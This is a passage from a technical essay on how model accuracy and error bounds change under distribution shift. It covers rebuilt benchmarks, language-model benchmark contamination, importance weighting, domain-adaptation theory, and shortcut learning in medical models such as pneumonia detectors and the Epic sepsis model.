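| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

The three CIFAR-10 models lose almost exactly the same amount on this scale. Recht and colleagues read the slope of 1.69 as a sign that better models are more robust, but a uniformly harder test would also produce that slope. On ImageNet, the best network loses slightly more than AlexNet. This could be mild overfitting, or the new pictures could vary more in difficulty.

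The line also depends on a model's training data. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and applied them to CIFAR-10 categories without further training. On another rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, these networks lost less accuracy than the line for CIFAR-10 models predicts. Part of the usual drop seems to come from models learning quirks that CIFAR-10's training and test images share. The networks still did somewhat worse on the new images, which suggests those images are also harder.

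Some changes in the data break the pattern. Models that detected tumours in tissue samples with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the link between accuracy on the old and new data, unless the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment with coloured digits in which models that were more accurate on the old data were less accurate on the new data. The colour usually indicated the label in the training data but was less reliable in the new data, and many training labels were wrong. When training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels, higher accuracy on the old data again went with higher accuracy on the new data.

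Using the line requires first labelling new data for at least a few models. Several methods try to avoid this by estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs. One sets a confidence threshold on the old data and counts how many new predictions exceed it. Another measures how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It scored each method by how well it ranked the models, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the threshold and agreement methods both scored over 0.99. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the threshold method scored 0.72 and the agreement method 0.85. On the tumour data from a new hospital, the threshold method scored 0.30 and the agreement method −0.64, which means the agreement method tended to rank worse models higher.

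These methods are therefore most accurate where the old test already ranks models nearly correctly. A correct ranking also doesn't show how far accuracy has dropped. *ALSA* (2025) estimates accuracy directly, and its average error stays below ten points on every dataset tested, while each competing method exceeds ten points on at least one. That is good enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but an error of several points is too large to confirm that a model is wrong on only 2% of cases.

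### Rebuilt tests for language models

Language models train on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers from benchmarks, the public tests used to compare models. Researchers call this kind of leakage benchmark contamination.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made GSM1k, a new version of GSM8k, the set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answers differed. From the rest, they chose 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

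The researchers also checked whether the new problems were harder than the old ones from GSM8k. People asked to find the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets. The rebuilt image tests had no comparable control.

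In these tests from mid-2024, some models lost up to 8 points, and the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time lost little or nothing. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k. The top models had already passed 95% on GSM8k by June 2024, so neither test is much use for judging current models.

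Contamination explains only part of the drops. Models that gave the text of the old test a higher probability, a sign of having seen it, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few test problems in their training data, but their accuracy barely fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that scored best on GSM8k.

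Test questions have been leaking into training data for years. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites audits that flagged over 90% of the examples in some of GPT-3's tests in 2020, and over 16% of a well-known exam collection for Llama 2 in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that popular programming benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. According to OpenAI, leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models and leaked tasks would both raise scores, so the increase alone does not show how much the models improved.

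*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tests for memorised questions by removing one answer option and asking the model to fill it in. Three models that have since been replaced, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reproduced the missing option much less often for newly generated questions than for questions in existing benchmarks.

The most recent evidence is more worrying. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) compares models on 89 programming tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. It finds that leading models may be overfitting to the familiar versions, though this evidence is indirect because a small change can also make a task harder. More directly, some models reproduced whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. They did this before any fine-tuning,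 so the leak must have been in the text used for their initial training.

### Interpreting a drop

A drop in accuracy on new data matters only if it is larger than chance would likely produce. For a model with 95% accuracy, tested on 10,000 original cases and 2,000 new ones, a difference of one point could be due to chance. With 89 tasks and an accuracy of about 70%, a single score has a standard deviation of about five points. Comparing scores on two versions of the same tasks removes some of this noise, but a drop of a few points is still weak evidence of a real decline.

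If the drop is real, the next step is to compare it with the drops of other models, preferably including some that can't have been exposed to the old test. The comparison is best made on the probit scale, where a drop of three points from 98% is about as large as a drop of twelve points from 86%. If a CIFAR-10 model falls from 93% to 85%, it has lost as much as its peers, so the new images are probably harder for all of them. If it falls to 80%, it has lost much more than its peers, and its developers should look for leaked test cases or excessive tuning.

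Whatever the cause, a bound from the old test does not cover the new population. For the best CIFAR-10 model, 90 errors on 2,000 new images give an exact binomial bound on the error rate of about 5.3%, compared with 1.8% from the old test. A developer who can't say which set better resembles the cases the model will be used on should use the higher figure. The description of a population also has to be precise. In the ImageNet results, having ten workers instead of 40 judge each picture changed the measured accuracy by several percentage points.

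If a model's score doesn't drop on the new test, the model was probably not heavily tuned to the old one. But a new test built the same way can repeat the old test's labelling mistakes and leave out the same kinds of cases. It also stays fresh only as long as developers can't train on it or adjust their models to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept GSM1k private at first, though they had to send its questions to the companies whose models they tested.

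## Carrying a bound over to a different population

A bound from test or training data applies only to the population that supplied the examples. People often want to use the model elsewhere, for example in another hospital or on next year's products. They typically have many labelled examples from the old population but only unlabelled inputs from the new one. Bounding the new error rate from these data always requires an assumption about what has stayed the same.

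### Three kinds of shift

The probability of drawing an input x with label y splits into two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of label y given input x, and P(x | y) is the probability of input x among cases with label y. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift by which factor changes.

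In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but P(y | x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. In label shift, some labels become more or less common, but the inputs with a given label look the same. This happens in a winter outbreak of pneumonia if the disease looks the same on X-rays as it does in summer. In concept shift, the right label for a given input changes. If the mango stall moves to a town where people like their mangoes unripe, many of the same mangoes get the opposite label.

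The kind of shift matters because the same unlabelled data can imply different error rates. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that reads chest X-rays. In August 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and the model flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%. Suppose the old test data show that it flags half of the patients with pneumonia and 0.05% of the others. Under label shift, these two rates still hold in January. If a share q of January's patients is ill, the model flags

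0.5 · q + 0.0005 · (1 − q)

of all patients. Setting this equal to 5% gives q = 9.9%. The model misses half of these patients, so its error rate has risen from 0.1% to about 5.0%.

Suppose instead that half of the flagged patients are ill, as in August, which is the natural reading under covariate shift. The model would then be wrong about half of the 5% it flags, and its error rate would be about 2.5%. We can't tell from the X-rays alone which figure is right. Lipton and colleagues prefer to assume label shift for diagnosis, because a disease causes its symptoms and an outbreak needn't change what those symptoms look like. Their method also requires that every label in the new population occurs in the training data, and that the model's outputs differ enough between labels. If the model flagged ill and healthy patients equally often, q couldn't be estimated from the share of patients it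 flagged.

### Reweighting the old test cases

The standard tool for covariate shift is importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Suppose the factory whose output is 80% blue and 20% red has a scratch detector that is wrong on 1% of blue parts and 10% of red ones. Its error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If the factory switches to 20% blue and 80% red, the error rate rises to 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%, even though the model and its accuracy on each colour haven't changed.

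Importance weighting gets the second figure from the old test set. Each old case receives the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a blue part and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a red one. In 10,000 old test cases, we would expect 80 errors on blue parts and 200 on red ones. The weighted error is (80 × 0.25 + 200 × 4)/10,000 = 8.2%. The method works in general because the old frequencies cancel:

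Σ P_old(x) · w(x) · error(x) = Σ P_new(x) · error(x)

The weighted estimate is less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 2,000 red parts. A common rule divides the number of cases by the average squared weight, here 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25. By this rule, the 10,000 old cases give about as much precision as 3,100 cases from the new population. They give somewhat less for this detector, since most of its errors are on the red parts, which have the large weight.

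Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turn this into a guarantee. If M is the largest weight, V the average squared weight and m the number of cases, then for a fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_new ≤ weighted error + 2M·ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √( 2V·ln(1/δ)/m )

At 95% confidence, this puts the detector's new error rate below 12.7%. With only two kinds of part, it is better to bound each colour separately. The exact binomial upper bounds, each at 97.5% confidence, are about 1.2% for blue and 11.4% for red. Weighting these by the new mix of 20% blue and 80% red gives an upper bound of 9.4%, with at least 95% confidence overall.

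Both figures depend on the detector doing as well on new red parts as on old ones. If the factory has also switched to a glossier red paint, neither figure holds.

Colours are also easy to count, but for photographs or medical records, someone has to estimate the weights from samples of both populations. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) separates the resulting error into random noise in the weighted average and bias from wrong weights. More test cases reduce the noise but not the bias. If the factory wrongly believes that its new output is 70% red, the weighted error settles at 7.3% instead of 8.2% as it tests more parts. Enabe and Provasi train a network to estimate the weights, force them to average 1, and penalise large ones. On real data, one of their bounds held less often than guaranteed. It failed more often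 when there was more label shift, which the method assumes is absent.

### Kinds of case that the old data lack

Suppose the new output is 20% blue, 70% red and 10% green, and the factory never made green parts before. The weight for green would be 0.1/0, which is undefined. The weighted average omits the green parts and comes to 7.2%. The true error rate could be anything from 7.2%, if the detector is always right on green parts, to 17.2%, if it is always wrong on them. Collecting more of the old data can't narrow that range because none of it includes green parts.

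Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that where the old population has no cases, the relation between inputs and labels is undefined, so it makes no sense to ask whether that relation has changed. Cortes and colleagues mention a common case of missing data, in which a lender knows which borrowers defaulted but not which rejected applicants would have.

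Very rare cases are nearly as bad. If one old part in 10,000 was green, each green part has a weight of 1,000, so one error on a green part shifts an estimate based on 10,000 test cases by ten percentage points. Cortes and colleagues show the same effect in training with the correct weights supplied. When the old inputs varied only 0.3 times as widely as the new ones, the learned classifier was wrong almost half the time even after 5,000 examples. When they varied 0.75 times as widely, it learned quickly. For bell-shaped distributions with different spreads, the average squared weight becomes infinite once this ratio falls to about 0.71, which is between the values in the two experiments.

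### A bound from the distance between populations

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, need neither weights nor the assumption of covariate shift. For a model h from a chosen family of yes/no functions, they prove that

R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the input distributions of the two populations differ, as far as functions in this family can distinguish them. Any two functions in the family disagree at some rate on old inputs and at some rate on new ones. Half the divergence, ½d, is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, on the old population plus the new one, that any single function in the family achieves, and h* is the function that achieves it.

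The proof takes three steps:

1. On the new population, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So R_new(h) is at most R_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on old inputs.
3. On the old population, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most R_old(h) + R_old(h*).

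Adding these up gives the bound, since λ = R_old(h*) + R_new(h*).

Estimating d requires only unlabelled inputs. The developer mixes equal numbers of old and new inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of them, the estimate of ½d is 1 − 2e. For the factory's switch from 80/20 to 20/80, the rule "red means new" is wrong on 20% of the parts, so the estimate is 0.6. The bound on the detector's new error rate is then 2.8% + 60% + λ, although the true rate is 8.2%. The bound is this loose because it allows for a model that is wrong on every additional red part.

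The estimate can also be too low, because another classifier might separate the populations better. Recht and colleagues trained a network to distinguish old CIFAR-10 images from new ones, and it was right at most 53% of the time. That corresponds to a ½d of at most 0.06, yet some models were up to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new images. Either the network missed differences that affect accuracy, or λ was not small.

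Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using classifiers trained on reviews of other products to judge whether reviews of clothing were positive. When the training reviews were of books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, so the bound was vacuous. The bound still ranked the products correctly, since classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors.

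λ is the harder problem. Computing it requires the error of h* on the new population, and so requires labels from there. As Ben-David and colleagues remark, anyone with enough of those labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt an old classifier at all. For the reviews they treat λ as negligible, on the grounds that a classifier which recognises positive and negative words should work for any product. That is a reasonable judgement about language, but the unlabelled reviews can't confirm it. For mangoes in the town that likes them unripe, λ would be large, and the fruit on the stall would look exactly the same.

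### Why a better algorithm does not help

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learner, however sophisticated, can do without λ if it has labels only from the old population.

In one example, the inputs are marks on a finely divided ruler. The old population consists of the odd-numbered marks, all labelled 0, and the new population consists of the even-numbered marks. The family contains every rule that gives one label below some cut-off and the other above it. Any stretch of the ruler contains nearly the same share of each population, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no mark occurs in both populations and so none can change its label.

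The even marks might all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, however large the sample. If its answer is wrong on 10% of the even marks in one case, it is wrong on 90% in the other, so its error is 50% or more in at least one of them.

A small λ isn't enough either if the divergence is large. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are labelled 1 except those between 0.85 and 0.95, which are labelled 0. The new inputs all lie above 0.95. The learner has to pick a cut-off and label inputs 1 below it and 0 above it. The best cut-off on the old data is 0.85, which is wrong only on the top 5% of inputs. If the new inputs are labelled 1, this cut-off gets all of them wrong, while a learner that reweights the old data towards the top end gets them right. If they are labelled 0, the reweighting learner gets them all wrong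 and the unweighted one makes no errors. In both cases λ is at most 10%. The proof again places the two populations on alternate marks, which makes both cases consistent with covariate shift.

The bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ are enough together, but covariate shift with only one of them is not enough. Weighting worked on the coloured parts because the calculation also assumed that the detector's error rate would be the same on new red parts as on old ones. With X-rays, hardly any image occurs twice, so covariate shift by itself places almost no constraint on the labels, and the developer needs some reason to think that similar images have similar labels. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, give cases where, even under strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of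 these examples can be unlabelled ones from the new population.

### Bounds that can be estimated

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, replace λ with something measurable. Their method pairs old cases with new ones so that the inputs in each pair are, on average, as close together as possible. (A small extra term keeps the pairing unique.) It then measures the average distance between the paired inputs, A, and the average difference between their labels, B. If the loss is the difference between the model's predicted probability and the label, and the prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

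new loss ≤ old loss + L·A + B

With an old loss of 0.02, L = 2, A = 0.05 and B = 0.03, the new loss is at most 0.15. A yes/no verdict is wrong only if the probability is off by at least one half, so the error rate is at most twice the new loss, or 30%. Pairing also avoids undefined weights, because a green part can be paired with the most similar red one.

The bound assumes that L is known, which is realistic for a simple model or the last layer of a network but difficult for a whole large network. Measuring B also requires labelled examples from the new population, so the bound is still subject to the impossibility result in that respect. A developer who has those labels could instead count the model's errors on them. The computed value also isn't a bound at a stated confidence, because the guarantees for the estimates of A and B depend on unknown properties of both populations.

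The bound is mainly useful for diagnosis. Chen and Xia trained a network on 60 families of enzymes to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure, then applied the network to 120 other families. The estimated bound followed the actual error closely. Much of the bound came from B, so the relation between inputs and labels differed between families, and matching the inputs better would not have fixed that. On a collection of pictures in different artistic styles, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

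### Learners that may refuse

In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner sees labelled old examples and unlabelled new inputs, and either returns a model or rejects the task. With high probability, any model it returns must have new error of at most λ, plus the lowest old error in the family, plus a small tolerance ε. When the old and new inputs have the same distribution, the learner must also, with high probability, return a model, so it can't meet the error bound simply by always rejecting.

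Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens the guarantee. The new requirement is that for every function f in the family,

(rate at which h and f disagree on new inputs) ≤ (error of f on old data) + ε

The learner can check this without new labels. Applied to h*, it means h disagrees with h* on at most R_old(h*) + ε of the new inputs. Since h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree, its error on the new population is at most λ + ε. Suppose h*, the best function for both populations, is wrong on 2% of old cases and 3% of new ones, and no function has an error below 2% on the old cases. The earlier guarantee limited the new error to 7% plus ε, and this one limits it to 5% plus ε.

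These learners assume structure in the old inputs, for example that they follow a bell curve in every direction, but assume nothing about the new inputs. The learners can be slow. Stavropoulos proves that, for linear classifiers with many input features, the number of steps needed by a broad class of algorithms grows very quickly as ε shrinks.

More importantly, the guarantee still includes λ, which remains unknown. A learner of this kind rejects only in response to changes in the inputs, not in the labels. When the mango stall moves to the town that likes unripe fruit, the inputs have the same distribution as before, so the learner must accept, but its guarantee is worthless because λ is large. Stavropoulos also warns that reweighting the old data to resemble the new inputs can raise λ by any amount without the developer noticing.

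### Choosing between labels, weights, refusal and risk

Collecting labels from the new population is the only option that needs no assumption about how it differs from the old one, and it may take fewer labels than you might expect. In the factory, if the model made errors on 8.2% of about 1,600 parts drawn at random from the new output, the ceiling would be 9.4%, the same as from reweighting 10,000 old parts. This ceiling would hold even if the red paint had changed.

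New labels can also go into training, as long as they stay out of the test set. In an illustration based on the Amazon reviews, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues calculate that once there are about 3,130 labelled examples from the new population, adding old ones makes their bound worse. But Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing When Learning Boolean Functions*, shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a fast learner can do some tasks only if the training inputs come from a different distribution than the population of use. The examples are contrived, and they concern training, so they are no reason to test on any other population.

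Reweighting makes sense when labels are slow or expensive to get, the developer knows which kinds of case have become more common, and there are plenty of old examples of each kind. A few new labels can then test the assumption. If the detector's error rate on new red parts were still 10%, it would make 20 or more errors on 100 of them in only about 2 of every 1,000 checks, so 20 errors would be a good reason to drop the reweighted bound.

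Refusal can be partial. The factory could keep using the detector on blue parts and have people inspect the red and green ones until it has labels for them. Inspection takes labour, but the inspectors' verdicts provide the missing labels.

Accepting the risk is defensible if the worst case is tolerable. If 10% of the parts are green, the developer can count every green part as an error and see whether the product is still worth using. If the developer relies on an untested assumption instead, the claim should state it: the error rate is at most 9.4%, provided that the detector does as well on the new red parts as it did on the old ones. Whoever monitors the product then knows to check the red parts first.

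## Detecting failures caused by unplanned shifts

The factory knew it was about to make more red parts, but often nobody knows beforehand which change will matter, because nobody knows which input features the model relies on. A feature may predict the label well in the available data and badly everywhere else. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule based on such a feature a shortcut. It does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The codes stamped on Larson and Leach's tobacco documents offer such a shortcut. A held-out test set from the same source can't expose it, because the feature predicts the label there too.

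### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions. They used 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the same ones as in Schweighofer and colleagues' example of leakage, and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and split both sets by patient. They used another 3,807 images, from Indiana University's hospital network, only as an external test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

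A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. More surprisingly, its AUC was also much lower on images from either training institution alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

In the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases, and NIH about 80% of the other images. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. In 73% of pairs, the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the other image from NIH, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same institution, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues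 measured 0.861 for such a model.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but covering it would not have hidden the hospital's identity. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

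To test whether the networks relied on this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those two institutions and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same two institutions and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap of 0.26 is too large to be due to chance.

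Developers can still pool data from different hospitals, but they would be wrong to expect a score of 0.931 in Indiana. In the original data, the network trained on both institutions did better there than the networks trained on only one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, though the difference is within the margin of error.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, used data from 405,000 patient encounters to develop a model that predicts sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

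*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the Epic sepsis model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold studied, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%), and 12% of those alerts were correct. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

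Much of the difference came from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could therefore raise the score, and the model was credited with detecting a case the doctor had already noticed. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. A later, stricter analysis used only data from before patients with sepsis received treatments or tests. On that data, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

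This shortcut is harder to find than the one in the X-rays, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. A model that relies on these orders can pass a test at a new hospital and still be useless as an early warning. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk for collapsed lungs, where a network may learn to spot the chest tube that treats the condition and then miss untreated patients.

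Other hospitals got very different results from the same sepsis model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a second version. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

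Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the updated model does much more than detect cases that clinicians already suspect.

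The results still varied a lot by site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so neither could safely copy the other's threshold. At those settings, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model has no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

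### Models that differ only in their random seed

Two models can have the same test score and rely on different features. Suppose a model scores the mangoes at a stall by a·u + b·v, where u is +1 for a soft mango and −1 for a hard one, and v is +1 for a mango with a sticker and −1 for one without. The soft mangoes are the good ones, and the seller puts stickers on every soft mango and no others. Since u always equals v, only the sum a + b affects the predictions. Each step of gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

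One training run might end with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and another with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. The two models agree on every mango at this stall. At a stall that puts stickers on the hard mangoes instead, v = −u. Their scores become 0.8u and −0.6u, so the first model is always right and the second is always wrong.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. Accuracy on the usual test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard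 deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports that models meant for real use can do similarly well on a standard test set but behave differently on other inputs. Ten models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Among 100 language models that rated how similar two sentences are, some associated jobs with men or women much more closely than others did. This had little to do with their accuracy, so the task did not require the stereotype.

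In such cases a better model is available that scores just as well on the test, and the developer only needs a way to recognise it. Other shortcuts raise the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer detector that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink carried information that the picture of the skin might lack, so a model that ignored it would probably have scored lower, and retraining with another seed would not have helped.

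Any check on how a model behaves outside the population it was trained on has to use the exact model that people will rely on. If a developer retrains the model, even on the same data, the old results may no longer apply.

### Methods for learning stable features

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets in which the test cases come from new sources, such as hospitals, cameras or users, or in which the score depends on the group for which the model performs worst. The paper compares ordinary training with three methods meant to cope with such changes. All three use a record of which hospital, camera or group each training example came from.

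CORAL penalises differences between data sources in the averages and correlations of the network's internal features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains the network to learn features for which the same final classifier works best in every source. IRM should therefore avoid relying on a hospital's marks if their relation to disease varies between hospitals. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently does worst.

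The table shows scores, in percent, for five of the datasets. For the hospital and camera datasets, the reference is the score on familiar hospitals or cameras. For comments and reviews, it is the average score over all cases. For land use, it is the score of a model that also trained on some of the new data.

| Task and test | Reference | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
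| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Wild animals, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Product reviews, poorly served new users | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The special methods helped substantially only with the toxic comments, where every group in the test also occurred in the training data. On the other nine datasets, only CORAL beat ordinary training, and only on the animals, by less than two points. The tumour results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points for ordinary training.

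These drops don't show how common such failures are, because Koh and colleagues chose the datasets for their large drops. They looked at other real shifts that did little harm, including some across product categories and places, and left those out of the benchmark.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports a larger comparison of ordinary training with eight alternatives, using 45,900 trained networks and seven image collections. Each test used images from a source left out of training, such as sketches or a camera location. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best alternative 67.2%. No alternative beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of three methods for choosing the training settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four collections, probably because of a larger network, more varied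 training images and careful tuning.

The choice of settings explains part of this. One collection contains coloured digits. Colour predicts the label better than shape in two of its three sources but is misleading in the third. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using labelled images from the hidden source, IRM averaged 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used only images from the training sources, both scored about 52%. IRM could learn to ignore colour, but no one could tell from the training sources which settings achieved this.

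Later methods have made progress on specific problems. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 60% accuracy on the source with the misleading colour, compared with 21% for ordinary training. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses the order in which the data were collected to look for features that show no trend over time, so it needs no list of sources. It worked in numerical experiments and for a simulated robot facing tables and objects in new colours, but this is much weaker evidence than a test on ten real datasets.

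Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue instead for ordinary training with a limit on the model's complexity, and for choosing that limit by holding out one source at a time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that settings chosen this way performed worse, but for ordinary training most of the drop in performance came from the coloured digits. I would still start with ordinary training, and use Group DRO if the groups are known and the worst one matters most.

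All these methods work only if the shortcut varies within the training data. If every stall in the data puts stickers on its soft mangoes, the examples alone can't show that the stickers don't matter.

Pretraining on a much larger collection helps more, but does not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a network that had first trained on about 300 million other images. Its accuracy was 55.5% on the pixelated images, compared with 19.7% without this pretraining, and 52.0% on photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 25.9%. Yet the accuracy of copies that differed only in how fine-tuning started still varied about five times as much on those photographs as on comparable ordinary ones. These results are from 2020, and today's pretrained models are far larger, so the amount of variation may have changed. A developer can measure it by fine-tuning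 the same model several times.

### Finding failures before release

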